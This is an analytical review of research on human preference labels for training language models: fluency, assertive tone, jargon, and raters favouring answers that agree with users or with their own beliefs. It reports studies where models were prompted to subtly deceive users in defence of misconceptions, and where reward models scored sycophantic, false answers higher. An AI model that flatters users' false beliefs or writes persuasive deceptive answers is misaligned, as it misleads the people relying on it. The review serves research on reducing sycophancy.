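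To explain their results, Fazio and colleagues compared two models of how people judge a statement. In one, a person first searches her memory and relies on fluency only if she finds nothing relevant. In the other, fluency comes first and can lead her to answer "true" before she uses what she knows. Let K be the probability that she retrieves the relevant knowledge, F the probability that fluency makes her answer "true", and G the probability that she guesses "true" when neither helps. For a false statement, the models predict:

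Knowledge first: P("true") = (1 − K)(F + (1 − F)G)

Fluency first: P("true") = F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G

Suppose K is 0.9 and G is 0.5, and that repetition raises F from 0.1 to 0.3. If knowledge comes first, repetition raises the share of people who accept the falsehood from 5.5% to 6.5%. If fluency comes first, repetition raises it from 14.5% to 33.5%. The models make identical predictions for true statements, so only falsehoods that people know to be false can distinguish between them.

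Later work casts doubt on Fazio and colleagues' finding that the fluency-first model fitted their data better than the knowledge-first model. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) points out that their knowledge-first model had more parameters than the data could determine. Its revised version, which allows people to use their knowledge less effectively on false statements than on true ones, did about as well as the fluency-first model on existing data. Two new experiments with 324 participants, designed to distinguish the models, strongly favoured the knowledge-first version.

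According to the newer evidence, knowledge can protect informed raters, but only when they retrieve it. Under the revised model's assumptions, using that knowledge is harder when a statement is false, because a false statement is a poorer reminder of the relevant fact than a true one, and the reader must also notice that the statement conflicts with the fact. A specialist skimming a fluent paragraph may know the relevant fact and still not think of it. Mixed pairs may make the fact easier to recall than it was in the experiments, because the correction is on the screen.

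### What crowdworkers miss in assertive answers

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) gives the most direct evidence on language models' answers. One group of crowdworkers marked 900 answers for ten kinds of error, and a separate group rated the same answers for overall quality. The answers were news summaries, product descriptions and instructions for everyday tasks. Refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's quality score most. Factual errors and misstatements of the request lowered it much less.

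The crowdworkers also had trouble separating factual errors from other faults. As an attention test, the researchers sometimes showed them an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant but no more likely to be false, and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. The crowdworkers still marked more factual errors in them. Hosking and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers form a quick overall impression and let it affect their more specific judgements, which is close to the substitution account.

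In a second experiment, they varied the tone of the answers by adding an instruction, or preamble, to the prompt. One preamble asked for a cautious and uncertain answer, as if from someone unfamiliar with the topic, and another asked for an authoritative and persuasive one. A third asked for simple words suitable for a child, and a fourth asked for long words and technical terms. Five language models produced 1,500 answers in total. Different groups of crowdworkers marked errors, rated quality and rated tone, and none of them saw the preambles.

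A change of tone might also change how many errors an answer contains, so the three researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves. They left out refusals, which the cautious preamble had raised from 3.5% to 24% of answers. The results for factual errors were:

| Preamble | Answers in which crowdworkers marked a factual error | Answers in which the researchers marked one | Difference in points (from unrounded figures) |
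|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 16.1 |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 5.4 |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 22.3 |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% | 19.9 |
| Complex words | 4.4% | 18.6% | 14.3 |

Crowdworkers marked factual errors in fewer answers than the researchers did in every style. They marked a little over half as many as the researchers among cautious answers, but less than a tenth as many among assertive ones. The researchers found errors in about twice as many assertive answers as cautious ones, while crowdworkers marked errors in less than a third as many assertive answers as cautious ones. An assertive tone therefore made answers look more accurate to crowdworkers, although those answers were, if anything, less accurate. The cautious answers probably contained fewer errors because they tended to be shorter. For misstatements of the request, the gap between crowdworkers and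 researchers was also larger for assertive answers, at 16.7 points compared with 6 for cautious ones.

The researchers' figures are rough. They checked only about 60 answers for each of the five styles, 300 in total, so the apparent doubling of real errors could be partly chance. The researchers also knew which hypothesis they were testing. The crowdworkers' figures are based on far more answers, and only a large mistake in the researchers' checks would reverse the result.

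Hosking and colleagues call their own judgements "expert", but they were not specialists in the subjects of the answers and had no obvious advantage over crowdworkers in knowledge of household products or everyday tasks. They did, however, check the answers carefully. The crowdworkers were instructed to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, but they received £0.60 for each pair of answers and typically earned over £13 an hour, which implies that they spent less than three minutes on each pair. In that time they had to look for seven kinds of error in two answers. The gap in the table is therefore better evidence of the effect of checking than of the effect of expertise.

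The experiment supports the prediction about raters who hold no belief, because few crowdworkers can have had firm opinions about most of the details in these answers. Its support for the other prediction is more mixed. Tone had no significant effect on crowdworkers' counts of irrelevant material, bad formatting or self-contradiction, all of which they could judge from the page. But it did seem to affect repetition, which is just as visible. In assertive answers, the researchers found repetition 10.5% of the time and crowdworkers only 1.2%. In answers with no preamble, the rates were 5.1% for the researchers and 3.2% for crowdworkers. Perhaps an assertive answer makes readers less alert to faults in general, including some they could easily have seen.

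Overall quality ratings also correlated with ratings of assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). These correlations don't show whether assertiveness raised the quality ratings. Crowdworkers rated how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, so better answers may have earned higher scores for tone too. Quality ratings followed an answer's errors more closely when the raters had just checked it for errors. Raters may therefore have some ability to judge accuracy that they don't use unless asked.

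Hosking and colleagues also looked for signs that training on human feedback makes language models more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same rated quality. They treat this result as preliminary because the two models differ in many other ways.

### Jargon, vagueness and agreement in isolation

Not every surface cue sways raters. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested people's reactions to length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user, one at a time. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to strengthen one feature and then rewrite the result to remove it, so that both versions in the pair were GPT-4o rewrites. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers took the majority choice.

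People preferred the version with more jargon in only 20.9% of pairs and the longer version in 33.7%. They chose the more agreeable version about half the time. Four reward models, all trained on the same large collection of preference data, chose the jargon version in 47.5% of pairs on average and the longer one in 60.1%. They also chose the vaguer version about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of those pairs. (Three of the researchers judged vagueness themselves, because the questions often required knowledge of their field.)

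The jargon result counts against a simple version of the substitution account, in which technical wording always impresses non-specialists. But this experiment made substitution unlikely. The two versions were meant to make the same points, so raters didn't have to work out which was more accurate, and the added jargon was easy to notice. Raters also had to explain their choices in writing.

In a sample of 2,500 ordinary comparisons from the reward models' training data, the result was different. When only one answer contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time. Answers with jargon may also have had better content, or raters may have been less critical of jargon when the answers differed in several other ways. Bharadwaj and colleagues favour something like the second explanation.

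In either case, a reward model can learn to favour jargon because it tends to appear in winning answers. Across the five features, the average correlation was +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices. Reward models can therefore learn to favour surface cues that raters would reject if they saw them in isolation. Training on extra pairs in which the losing answer had more jargon reduced the reward models' preference for jargon by about 26 points, to roughly the human level.

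The even split on agreement is harder to interpret because the comparison tested people's liking for a supportive tone more than their willingness to accept a false statement. The prompts expressed opinions, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical technique, and the rewrites made the answers more validating without going "over the top". Language models, which developers often use as judges in place of human raters, chose the more agreeable version about 75 to 85% of the time. On these prompts at least, replacing people with a language model would have increased the bias towards the user's opinion.

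### When confidence and fluency are good signs

A confident tone is sometimes a good reason to believe someone. In earlier studies that Sah and colleagues review, advisors expressed the confidence they felt, and the more confident ones were often more accurate, though in some studies the relationship was weak or absent. If a rater cannot tell which of two answers is true, but the more confident one is right 60% of the time, she should choose it. Complex wording may also be informative. Hosking and colleagues counted fewer factual errors in answers written in complex language than in those written in simple language, but crowdworkers did not notice the difference.

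Both experiments on confidence set the tone of the answers artificially, which broke any connection it normally has with accuracy. They show that people rely on tone even when it is uninformative, but participants may have been applying a rule that works reasonably well elsewhere. Testing whether this rule works for language models would require comparing the tone of answers with no added preamble against careful counts of their errors.

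Even if the rule works at first, training can make it less useful. Suppose a language model's right answers sound assured 80% of the time and its wrong ones 50% of the time. A rater comparing one right and one wrong answer picks the assured one if only one sounds assured, and otherwise guesses. She is right 65% of the time. Now suppose the reward model learns from such labels to give every assured answer one extra point. After the idealised training described earlier, with its strength β set at 2, right answers sound assured 97% of the time and wrong ones 88%, so most of the mistakes users see sound assured. When only one answer sounds assured, it is still right four times out of five, but this now happens in 14% of pairs instead of 50%. The rater's accuracy therefore falls to 54%.

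Human advisors who give confident but wrong answers risk their reputations, as happened in Sah and colleagues' experiments when participants learned the truth. Training penalises a model for such an answer only if raters recognise that it is wrong.

In a mixed pair, the usefulness of a rater's own belief depends on her prior accuracy, which training the language model doesn't change unless she starts to get her beliefs from the model. An informed rater who chooses answers that match her beliefs can therefore keep giving useful labels after tone has become a poor guide to which answer is correct, while a rater who knew nothing about the subject and relied on tone would be close to guessing.

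## Whether agreement bias grows when claims are harder to judge

If raters rely on their beliefs and on an answer's tone when they can't tell which answer is right, they should choose the agreeing answer in a mixed pair more often as claims get harder to judge. An experiment by Sharma and colleagues comes close to testing this. It uses false beliefs that range from the claim that climate change is a hoax to the claim that the sun looks yellow from space.

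### The misconception experiment

The researchers assembled 266 misconceptions. About 75 came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether language models repeat common falsehoods, and about 50 from *Maintenance Phase*, a podcast about health fads and bad nutritional advice. GPT-4 generated the rest from these examples, and one researcher checked its suggestions using web searches and GPT-4.

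In each prompt, the user states a misconception as an opinion and asks what the assistant thinks. A version of Claude 1.3 trained only for helpfulness wrote both answers. One refuted the claim. For the other, which agreed with the user, the researchers told the model to deceive people subtly and avoid obvious untruths. They generated 4,096 of these deceptive paragraphs and kept the one a reward model scored highest, because they wanted answers like those a highly capable but sycophantic model might write. They describe no similar selection for the corrections. The agreeing answer therefore had an advantage it wouldn't have in an ordinary pair, so raters would probably make fewer mistakes in practice.

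Five crowdworkers who had passed a screening for this kind of work compared each pair, which produced 1,330 labels. They saw only the prompt and the two answers, and chose the better one. The researchers told them not to check facts with outside sources. None of the crowdworkers was the user who held the misconception, so they had no opinion of their own to defend unless they shared it. Sharma and colleagues expected this separation to make the labels more reliable.

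The crowdworkers usually chose the correction, but they did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 behaved similarly. It was trained on people's judgements of helpfulness and a language model's judgements of harmlessness. It usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest of eight difficulty levels it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time, or on about 15 of 33 misconceptions. When the correction gave no reasons, as in "That seems wrong to me", the agreeing answer scored higher 95% of the time. A reader learns almost nothing from such a correction, so this result may reflect the missing explanation more than a preference for agreement.

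To see how these scores might affect training, the researchers prompted the helpful-only model to defend each misconception, sampled 4,096 answers, and selected the one the reward model scored highest. Some answers refuted the misconception despite the instructions. Across all the misconceptions, selecting by score reduced agreement with the false claims. But on the hardest level, the selected answer failed to refute the claim about 75% of the time. A perfect judge of truth would have failed about 25% of the time, because in those cases none of the 4,096 answers clearly refuted the claim. So for about half of the hardest misconceptions, a refutation was available but the reward model scored another answer higher.

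The same reward model did somewhat better when the researchers added an opening exchange in which the user asks the assistant to assess only the claim's accuracy and ignore the user's beliefs. Its ordinary scores therefore didn't reflect everything it could detect. The crowdworkers may also have been able to detect more than their choices showed, since their instructions were to pick the better answer and didn't mention accuracy. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, quality ratings followed an answer's errors more closely when raters had just looked for errors.

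### What makes a misconception hard

Sharma and colleagues measured difficulty by asking Claude 2 whether each misconception was true or false and recording the probability it gave to "true". They describe this probability as a proxy for how likely a person is to believe the misconception. They used it to sort the misconceptions into eight levels of about 33 each.

Claude 2 gave 76% of the misconceptions a probability below 1%, and these fill roughly the first six levels. Most of the scale therefore ranks claims by differences of less than one percentage point. A claim that Claude 2 easily rejects may be hard for a crowdworker to judge, and vice versa. The examples below come from the researchers' list, but the last two columns are rough guesses because nobody measured them.

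| Misconception | Level | Do many people believe it? | Can a rater test it without looking anything up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The discovery of the Higgs boson showed that string theory is true | 1 | Probably not | Only if she knows some physics |
| √(a + b) = √a + √b | 6 | Some students do | Yes, by trying 9 and 16 |
| The product of two irrational numbers is always irrational | 8 | Few have an opinion | Yes, because √2 × √2 = 2 |
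| It is dangerous to wake a sleepwalker | 8 | Probably | No |
| The sun is yellow when viewed from space | 8 | Probably | Only if she knows some optics |

Harder misconceptions may be harder for raters to check, more widely believed, or both, and the experiment doesn't separate these possibilities. Each view of agreement bias can therefore explain the result. Suppose 10% of raters hold an easy misconception and 40% hold a hard one, the rest know the truth, and everyone chooses the answer that fits their own belief 90% of the time. The agreeing answer then wins 18% of comparisons on the easy misconception and 42% on the hard one. The same win rates result if no rater holds a belief about either claim, but raters can recognise the true answer 82% of the time on the easy one and 58% of the time on the hard one.

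The list of misconceptions could help a little to distinguish these explanations. Some of the mathematical claims at the hardest level have a counterexample that a rater can verify on paper, and a good correction would supply it. If crowdworkers chose the correction much more often for these claims than for the sleepwalker claim, that would suggest that being able to check a correction matters even when Claude 2's probabilities are similar. The comparison would be rough, because there are only five labels per pair and a handful of suitable claims.

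Sharma and colleagues defend their measure of difficulty by pointing out that people chose the correction less often at higher difficulty levels. This is a fair reason to think the scale captures something about people, but it means the same trend can't also be an independent test of whether difficulty in checking a claim causes mistakes. The reward model's results are even less independent. Anthropic built both the reward model and Claude 2, probably from much of the same text, so the two would tend to score the same claims as plausible.

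Some of the "misconceptions" may be true, as the researchers acknowledge. The hardest level includes the claims that learning music helps boost your thinking and that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease, both of which are at least arguable. Such mislabeled claims should be most common at the hardest level, because Claude 2 will tend to give a true claim a high probability. Suppose raters choose the true answer 80% of the time at every level, but four of the 33 hardest misconceptions are true. Raters would then appear to choose the wrong answer 20% of the time at the easier levels and 27% of the time at the hardest, even though they were equally accurate at every level.

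### Agreement or guessing

Every user in the experiment is wrong, so the agreeing answer is always the false one, and a rater who picks it may have no bias towards agreement. A rater who cannot tell which answer is true and guesses will pick the agreeing one half the time. As claims get harder and more raters guess, the agreeing answer's share will rise towards 50% even if no one prefers agreement. The reward model preferred the agreeing answer 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions, which is close to what guessing would give.

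To distinguish bias from guessing, we would need matching prompts in which the user is right and a persuasive answer wrongly contradicts them. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 40% of the time when the user is wrong. If they choose it 60% of the time when the user is right, they are 60% accurate in both cases and show no lean towards the user's belief. If they choose it 80% of the time when the user is right, they favour agreement more than its correctness justifies. To test for bias towards the rater's own belief, we would instead need raters to state their beliefs before they see the answers.

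The experiment shows that labels on mixed pairs become less accurate as false claims become more plausible to Claude 2. It is weaker evidence that agreement bias increases, whether toward the user's belief or the rater's.

Whether raters are guessing or actually prefer the agreeing answer matters for training, because evenly split guesses teach the reward model no preference, while a real majority for the agreeing answer increases agreement. An average near 50% could come from pairs on which everyone guesses, or from pairs on which most raters reject half of the misconceptions and accept the other half. Training on the second set would teach a language model to repeat the misconceptions that most raters accept.

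### What adding raters does

Sharma and colleagues suggest combining the preferences of more people as one way to reduce sycophancy, and they report their results both for the average crowdworker and for the majority of the five. Whether a majority vote helps depends on how often a single rater gets that particular pair right. If each of five raters independently chooses the correction with probability p, the majority chooses it with probability:

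P(majority chooses the correction) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

| One rater chooses the correction | A majority of five chooses it |
|---|---|
| 80% | 94% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 32% |
| 20% | 6% |

Majority voting removes random errors by individual raters, but when most raters lean the wrong way, it removes the minority's correct labels. Adding raters strengthens both effects. With 25 raters, the majority vote is right about 85% of the time if each rater is right 60% of the time, and about 15% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

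A majority vote therefore widens the difference in label accuracy between easy and hard misconceptions. Suppose individual raters choose the correction 80% of the time on three-quarters of the pairs and 40% of the time on the rest, for an average of 70%. Voting raises the average to about 79%, so a developer looking only at that figure would think it had worked. But the labels would become less accurate on the harder quarter, where the language model is most likely to learn a false belief.

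The calculation is the same whether 40% accuracy means that every rater is unsure or that most are confidently misinformed, as long as the five raters are drawn at random from the same large pool. We therefore couldn't tell which explanation is right by using larger groups or looking at the size of the majority. Voting also doesn't help if all the raters follow the same misleading cue, such as a confident tone, because they then tend to be wrong together.

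How the developer uses the five labels also matters. If the reward model trains on each label separately, extra raters make the estimate of the win rate more precise but don't change the win rate. If the developer keeps only the majority's choice, an agreeing answer that 60% of raters prefer wins 68% of the time in the training data. The score gap in its favour then grows from about 0.41 to 0.77, assuming that every mixed pair on the prompt has the same win rate and that the reward model fits the labels exactly. In the idealised training that Shapira and colleagues analyse, with β set at 5, a model that starts by agreeing with the false belief 30% of the time would end up agreeing 76% of the time with the separate labels and 95% of the time with the majority labels. If 60% of raters prefer the correction instead, using majority labels widens the score gap in the correction's favour.

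### When the user's claim is valid

Ordinary preference data includes many prompts in which the user is right, while the misconception experiment has none. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used ordinary preference data to test whether raters' preference for agreement depends on the validity of the user's claim. They drew up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept those in which the user makes at least one claim. After converting the four-way choices in Community Alignment into pairs, they had 18,060 comparisons from hh-rlhf, 12,759 from Chatbot Arena and 32,891 from Community Alignment.

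Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a Google language model, identified the user's claims in these examples and sorted them into seven categories. A claim is valid if good evidence supports it, invalid if evidence refutes it, unsupported if the evidence does not back it up, and contested if experts disagree. The other three categories are partly valid, value-based and unverifiable claims. As before, the margin is how often raters preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

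| User's claim | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
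| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |

*Margins in percentage points, from Bhattacharjee and colleagues.*

Many comparisons were ties, from 40% in hh-rlhf to 70% in Community Alignment. Excluding ties, raters preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in both hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Community Alignment contains more moral claims and more claims about the user's self-image than the other two, but this doesn't fully explain its small margin, because its margin on valid factual claims alone is still less than a third of theirs.

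The grader's judgements of which answer was more agreeable are noisy. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the grading with two other language models, any two graders gave the same verdict, counting ties, on only 54 to 61% of pairs. With all three graders, the overall margin was positive in every dataset and smallest in Community Alignment, but the order of the other two datasets depended on the grader. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, hh-rlhf's margin fell to 7.1 points and Chatbot Arena's rose to 10.2. Random errors would usually make real margins look smaller, but errors that depend on the type of claim could distort the comparisons between rows.

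Results on factual claims give some support to the hopeful view. In all three datasets, raters favoured agreement more when the user's claim was valid than when it was contested. This is also evidence against the prediction that raters favour agreement more whenever claims are harder to judge, since a claim that divides experts should be hard for any rater. However, agreeing with a valid claim is correct, and raters give some credit for correctness. The stronger preference for agreement on valid claims could therefore come from this credit added to a bias towards agreement that is the same for both kinds of claim.

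Contested factual claims may isolate that lean better, because neither agreeing nor disagreeing is clearly correct. The margins for these claims are about 10 points in hh-rlhf, 8 in Chatbot Arena and 1 in Community Alignment. Raters may be favouring tact towards the user, answers that match their own beliefs, or some other difference between the answers, such as fluency. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset with many valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to associate agreement with reward in general. A reward model that fitted every label exactly would distinguish warranted from unwarranted agreement, but a real one has to generalise to prompts it hasn't seen, and it may not recognise which claims are false.

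Results for moral claims vary more between datasets. The margin was 11 points lower for invalid claims than for contested ones in hh-rlhf and about 6 points lower in Community Alignment, but about 4 points higher in Chatbot Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena's voters may choose the answer they personally prefer, while Community Alignment's raters may pay more attention to values. This would explain the result, since someone who asks a chatbot about a real quarrel with a friend may want to hear that they were right.

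The moral results are better evidence that some raters like support for the user's position, including when the rater is the user, than they are for either view. Raters can't look up whether the user treated a friend fairly, so difficulty in checking facts is unlikely to be the main cause of this preference. Knowledge of a subject may not help much either.

The grader also judged how open each user seemed to correction. In all three datasets, raters favoured agreement with valid claims more strongly when the user seemed closed to disagreement. Among users who seemed open, the margin in Chatbot Arena was +13.4 points for valid claims of all kinds and −3.5 for invalid ones, so voters there preferred some resistance when they seemed open to it and their claims were invalid. The corresponding margins were +13.9 and +6.7 in hh-rlhf, and +3.2 and +4.1 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters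 rate answers to their own questions, so a user who sounds open is probably a rater who is less sure. Belief-matching should then be weaker, as the argument for informed raters predicts. Another possible explanation is that people who ask for criticism enjoy agreement less.

### Invalid factual claims

The most relevant comparison for mixed pairs is between valid and invalid claims of fact. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report it only for American raters in Community Alignment. Their margin was +10.1 points for invalid factual claims, +3.4 for valid ones and −4.4 for contested ones. Taken at face value, these raters favoured agreement most when the user was wrong, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the hopeful view were right.

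The sample is too small to support that conclusion. If we cautiously count each of the roughly 125 choices on invalid claims once, the +10.1-point margin has a 95% margin of error of about 12 points. The 6.7-point difference between invalid and valid claims is about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The grader also classified each example by its least valid claim, and Community Alignment examples contained about two claims on average. Some preferred answers may therefore have agreed with a valid claim the user made alongside the invalid one.

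In the row on unverifiable claims, "unverifiable" describes claims about a user's personal experience, such as "My boss yelled at me today", which outsiders can't confirm. A rater who wrote that sentence knows whether it is true. The grader would also label a correct statement about a drug dose as valid even if the rater had never heard of the drug and couldn't look it up. None of the seven labels describes whether the rater could check the claim, so the row doesn't test whether raters favour agreement when they can't check.

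Bhattacharjee and colleagues also did not compare raters by expertise. In Community Alignment, they could separate American raters from others, but they could not tell which raters knew a subject. In the misconception experiment, Sharma and colleagues calculated how often each crowdworker chose the correction. A crowdworker could have chosen it often because they knew the subject, read carefully or received easier pairs. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have had to ask the crowdworkers what they believed before showing them the answers.

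## Whether experts favour their own beliefs less than others do

The case for informed raters depends on specialists being right more often than other people and knowing when they may be wrong. Since the 1970s, researchers have tested part of this by giving scientists and clinicians evidence or advice that agreed with or contradicted their beliefs. None of these experiments collected preference labels for training. The specialists usually judged one study or recommendation at a time instead of choosing between two answers, and experts still disagreed about the answers to some of the questions.

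### Referees and unwelcome results

For *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) sent a short manuscript to 75 guest reviewers of a behaviourist psychology journal, and 67 returned a review. Behaviourists at the time recommended rewarding children for good work. Critics argued that rewards undermine a child's own interest in a task, but almost all behaviourists denied this. The manuscript described an invented experiment on this question, in which preschool children won toys for solving puzzles.

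Every referee read the same introduction and methods. For some, the results supported the behaviourists. For others, Mahoney swapped the labels on two curves in the graph so that the same data counted against them. Another group saw no results at all. Average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 6, were:

| Rating | Welcome results | No results | Unwelcome results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the topic | 5.2 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
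| Methods | 4.2 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Recommendation to publish | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.8 |

The results therefore changed the rating of identical methods by 1.8 points. Referees who saw no results were about as willing to publish as those who saw welcome ones, so the bias in recommendations seems to come more from penalising unwelcome results than from rewarding welcome ones. Two other groups read ambiguous results, with a discussion that supported the referees' view in one group and opposed it in the other. Both groups generally recommended rejection.

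A typing mistake that Mahoney had overlooked provided an unplanned test. The manuscript described dividing eight children into groups of three, which is impossible, and a table later showed 12 children. Only three of the 12 referees whose manuscript had welcome results pointed out the problem, compared with ten of the 14 whose manuscript had unwelcome results. The groups are small, but the difference is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

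The mistake was equally easy for both groups to find, so a specialist's beliefs seem to affect how hard she checks as well as what she concludes. Suppose each answer in a mixed pair contains one slip, and a rater notices slips at the same rates as these referees. She would find only the slip in the answer that contradicts her in 54% of pairs, and only the slip in the answer that agrees with her in 7%. In the first case, she could give an accurate reason for rejecting the contradicting answer even though the other is equally flawed.

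Emerson and colleagues ran a larger trial with 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals, summarised in EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010). The reviewers found more errors in a clinical trial report when it announced no difference between treatments than when it announced a positive finding. They may have had no opinion about the treatments, so this result concerns a preference for positive findings more than a preference for findings that match one's beliefs. Still, it suggests that Mahoney's unplanned result was not a fluke, since a paper's conclusion again changed how many faults reviewers found.

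Mahoney inferred his referees' beliefs from their connection with the journal instead of asking them. He also had no comparison group of non-specialists, so his experiment can't show whether expertise made the bias larger or smaller.

### Telepathy and astrology

*The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (Koehler, 1993) describes two studies that address some of these problems. In the first, Koehler gave advanced graduate students in the sciences weak or strong beliefs about two invented issues, then showed them research reports of high or low quality. They rated a report more highly when it agreed with the belief he had given them, and the effect was larger when the belief was strong. Because Koehler created the beliefs himself, the effect can't be explained by better judges of evidence happening to hold certain views. The result also fits the news model's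 prediction that people rely more on their beliefs when they are surer of them.

Koehler's second study surveyed scientists on both sides of the dispute over extrasensory perception. *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a blog post, reports that he wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, of whom 38% and 30% replied, or roughly 74 and 39 people. Each received a report of an invented telepathy experiment, in which a "receiver" tries to pick out an image that a "sender" in another place is looking at. The experiments varied in their results and the quality of their methods, such as how well they separated the sender from the receiver.

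Both sceptics and parapsychologists rated an experiment more highly when its results fitted their beliefs. This tendency was somewhat stronger among the sceptics, though the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.10). However, the sceptics' written comments were less critical of the well-designed experiment than of the badly designed one, while the parapsychologists criticised both equally.

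If telepathy doesn't exist, as most scientists think, the group with the more accurate belief also relied more on that belief. A large agreement effect therefore doesn't necessarily indicate a poor judge.

*Biased Evaluation of Abstracts Depending on Topic and Conclusion* (Hergovich and colleagues, 2010) reports the largest of these experiments on scientists. In it, 711 psychologists each evaluated a short abstract of a study that tried to predict 40 kinds of behaviour, such as drinking alcohol or lending money, from either astrology or the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits. The study's methods were of low, medium or high quality, and its results either confirmed or disconfirmed its hypotheses. Each psychologist saw one of the 12 combinations. The psychologists tended to give higher quality ratings when the results fitted their expectations, which here meant results that counted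 against astrology.

The main astrological factors predicted two of the 40 behaviours in the disconfirming abstracts, the number expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold, and 15 in the confirming ones. A psychologist who reads a confirming abstract has good reason to wonder whether the study had a problem that isn't mentioned in the abstract.

### How much of this is reasonable

MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, cites Koehler, who argues that some influence from prior beliefs is defensible. People should combine new evidence with what they already have reason to believe, so two scientists with different beliefs can read the same report, reason correctly and still disagree.

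The same reasoning can justify a lower opinion of the study itself, as it did for the newspaper that reported cold fusion. A psychologist who gives astrology a 1% chance of predicting behaviour has much more reason to doubt a study that supports it than one who gives it a 50% chance.

This defence applies better to faults a reader can't see than to faults visible in the text. Mahoney's referees could see the impossible group sizes. It may be sensible to read a surprising report more closely, but a reader who does so needs to remember that she read the unsurprising one less closely.

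There is also evidence that reasoning from prior knowledge doesn't fully explain the bias. MacCoun describes an experiment by Lord and colleagues in which the bias disappeared when participants considered how they would have evaluated the same study if it had found the opposite. Telling them to be unbiased didn't help. Participants with good reasons for marking a study down could have kept their lower ratings after considering the opposite result, so they apparently didn't find their reasons convincing on reflection.

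*Of preferences and priors* compared political partisans who rated a study's quality after learning its results with others who rated it beforehand. Across four experiments with 4,010 participants, prior beliefs and preferences about the results each independently biased evaluations. A prior belief can be a reason to doubt a study, but wanting its result to be false is not evidence against it. The partisans were judging politically relevant science, so specialists with less at stake might show less bias.

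MacCoun also discusses a different justification, which depends on the costs of error. Deciding whether to accept a claim requires a threshold of confidence as well as an estimate of how likely the claim is. If u(FP) is how bad it would be to accept the claim when it is false, and u(FN) how bad it would be to reject it when it is true, the threshold is:

p* = u(FP) / (u(FN) + u(FP))

Suppose a doctor compares an answer stating that a drug is safe in pregnancy with one warning against it. She thinks wrongly calling the drug safe is four times as bad as wrongly warning against it, so she will want to be 80% sure it is safe before she chooses the first answer. If she is only 70% sure, she will choose the warning even though she thinks it is probably mistaken. Her label then reflects caution more than belief, but a reward model trained on it cannot distinguish the two.

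MacCoun argues that this can excuse different verdicts but not different estimates of how strong the same evidence is. It therefore excuses a rater, who has to choose one answer, more than it excuses Mahoney's referees for how they rated the methods.

### Specialists and machine advice

Experiments on advice from AI systems are closer to a rater's work, because the specialist judges a machine's statement instead of another researcher's study. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, gave written cases to mental health professionals and to psychology students who knew how to assess and triage patients. Participants trusted and accepted a mock AI system's recommendations more when these matched their initial diagnosis, and those who reported more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that didn't match.

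In this experiment, participants who reported more expertise were more inclined to side with their own beliefs. Because they assessed their own expertise, the result could reflect greater confidence as much as greater skill. If the experienced participants were better diagnosticians, they were right to be more reluctant to give up their own views.

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave physicians accurate or inaccurate advice about chest X-rays. Human experts wrote the advice, but the researchers sometimes presented it as coming from an AI system. According to *Would Your Doctor Take AI's Advice?*, a summary of the work, the participants were 138 radiologists and 127 specialists in internal or emergency medicine, who had less experience with X-rays.

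Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI system, and the other physicians did not. But inaccurate advice made diagnoses significantly less accurate, whichever source the researchers named. Physicians therefore sometimes give up their own beliefs when they shouldn't. The results also suggest that a specialist's rating of advice may be a poor guide to how much the advice influences her.

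A general distrust of AI would affect preference labels less than it affected these ratings. A rater usually knows that both answers come from a language model, so if she marks both down equally, her choice between them won't change.

Physicians with less experience may also benefit more from advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports a later study by Gaube's group, in which AI annotations on chest X-rays significantly improved diagnoses by physicians outside radiology but helped radiologists only slightly. Radiologists may have had less room to improve, or they may have given the annotations less attention. But novices are also more likely to follow an AI system's recommendations blindly, according to work by Nourani and colleagues cited by Gomez, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University.

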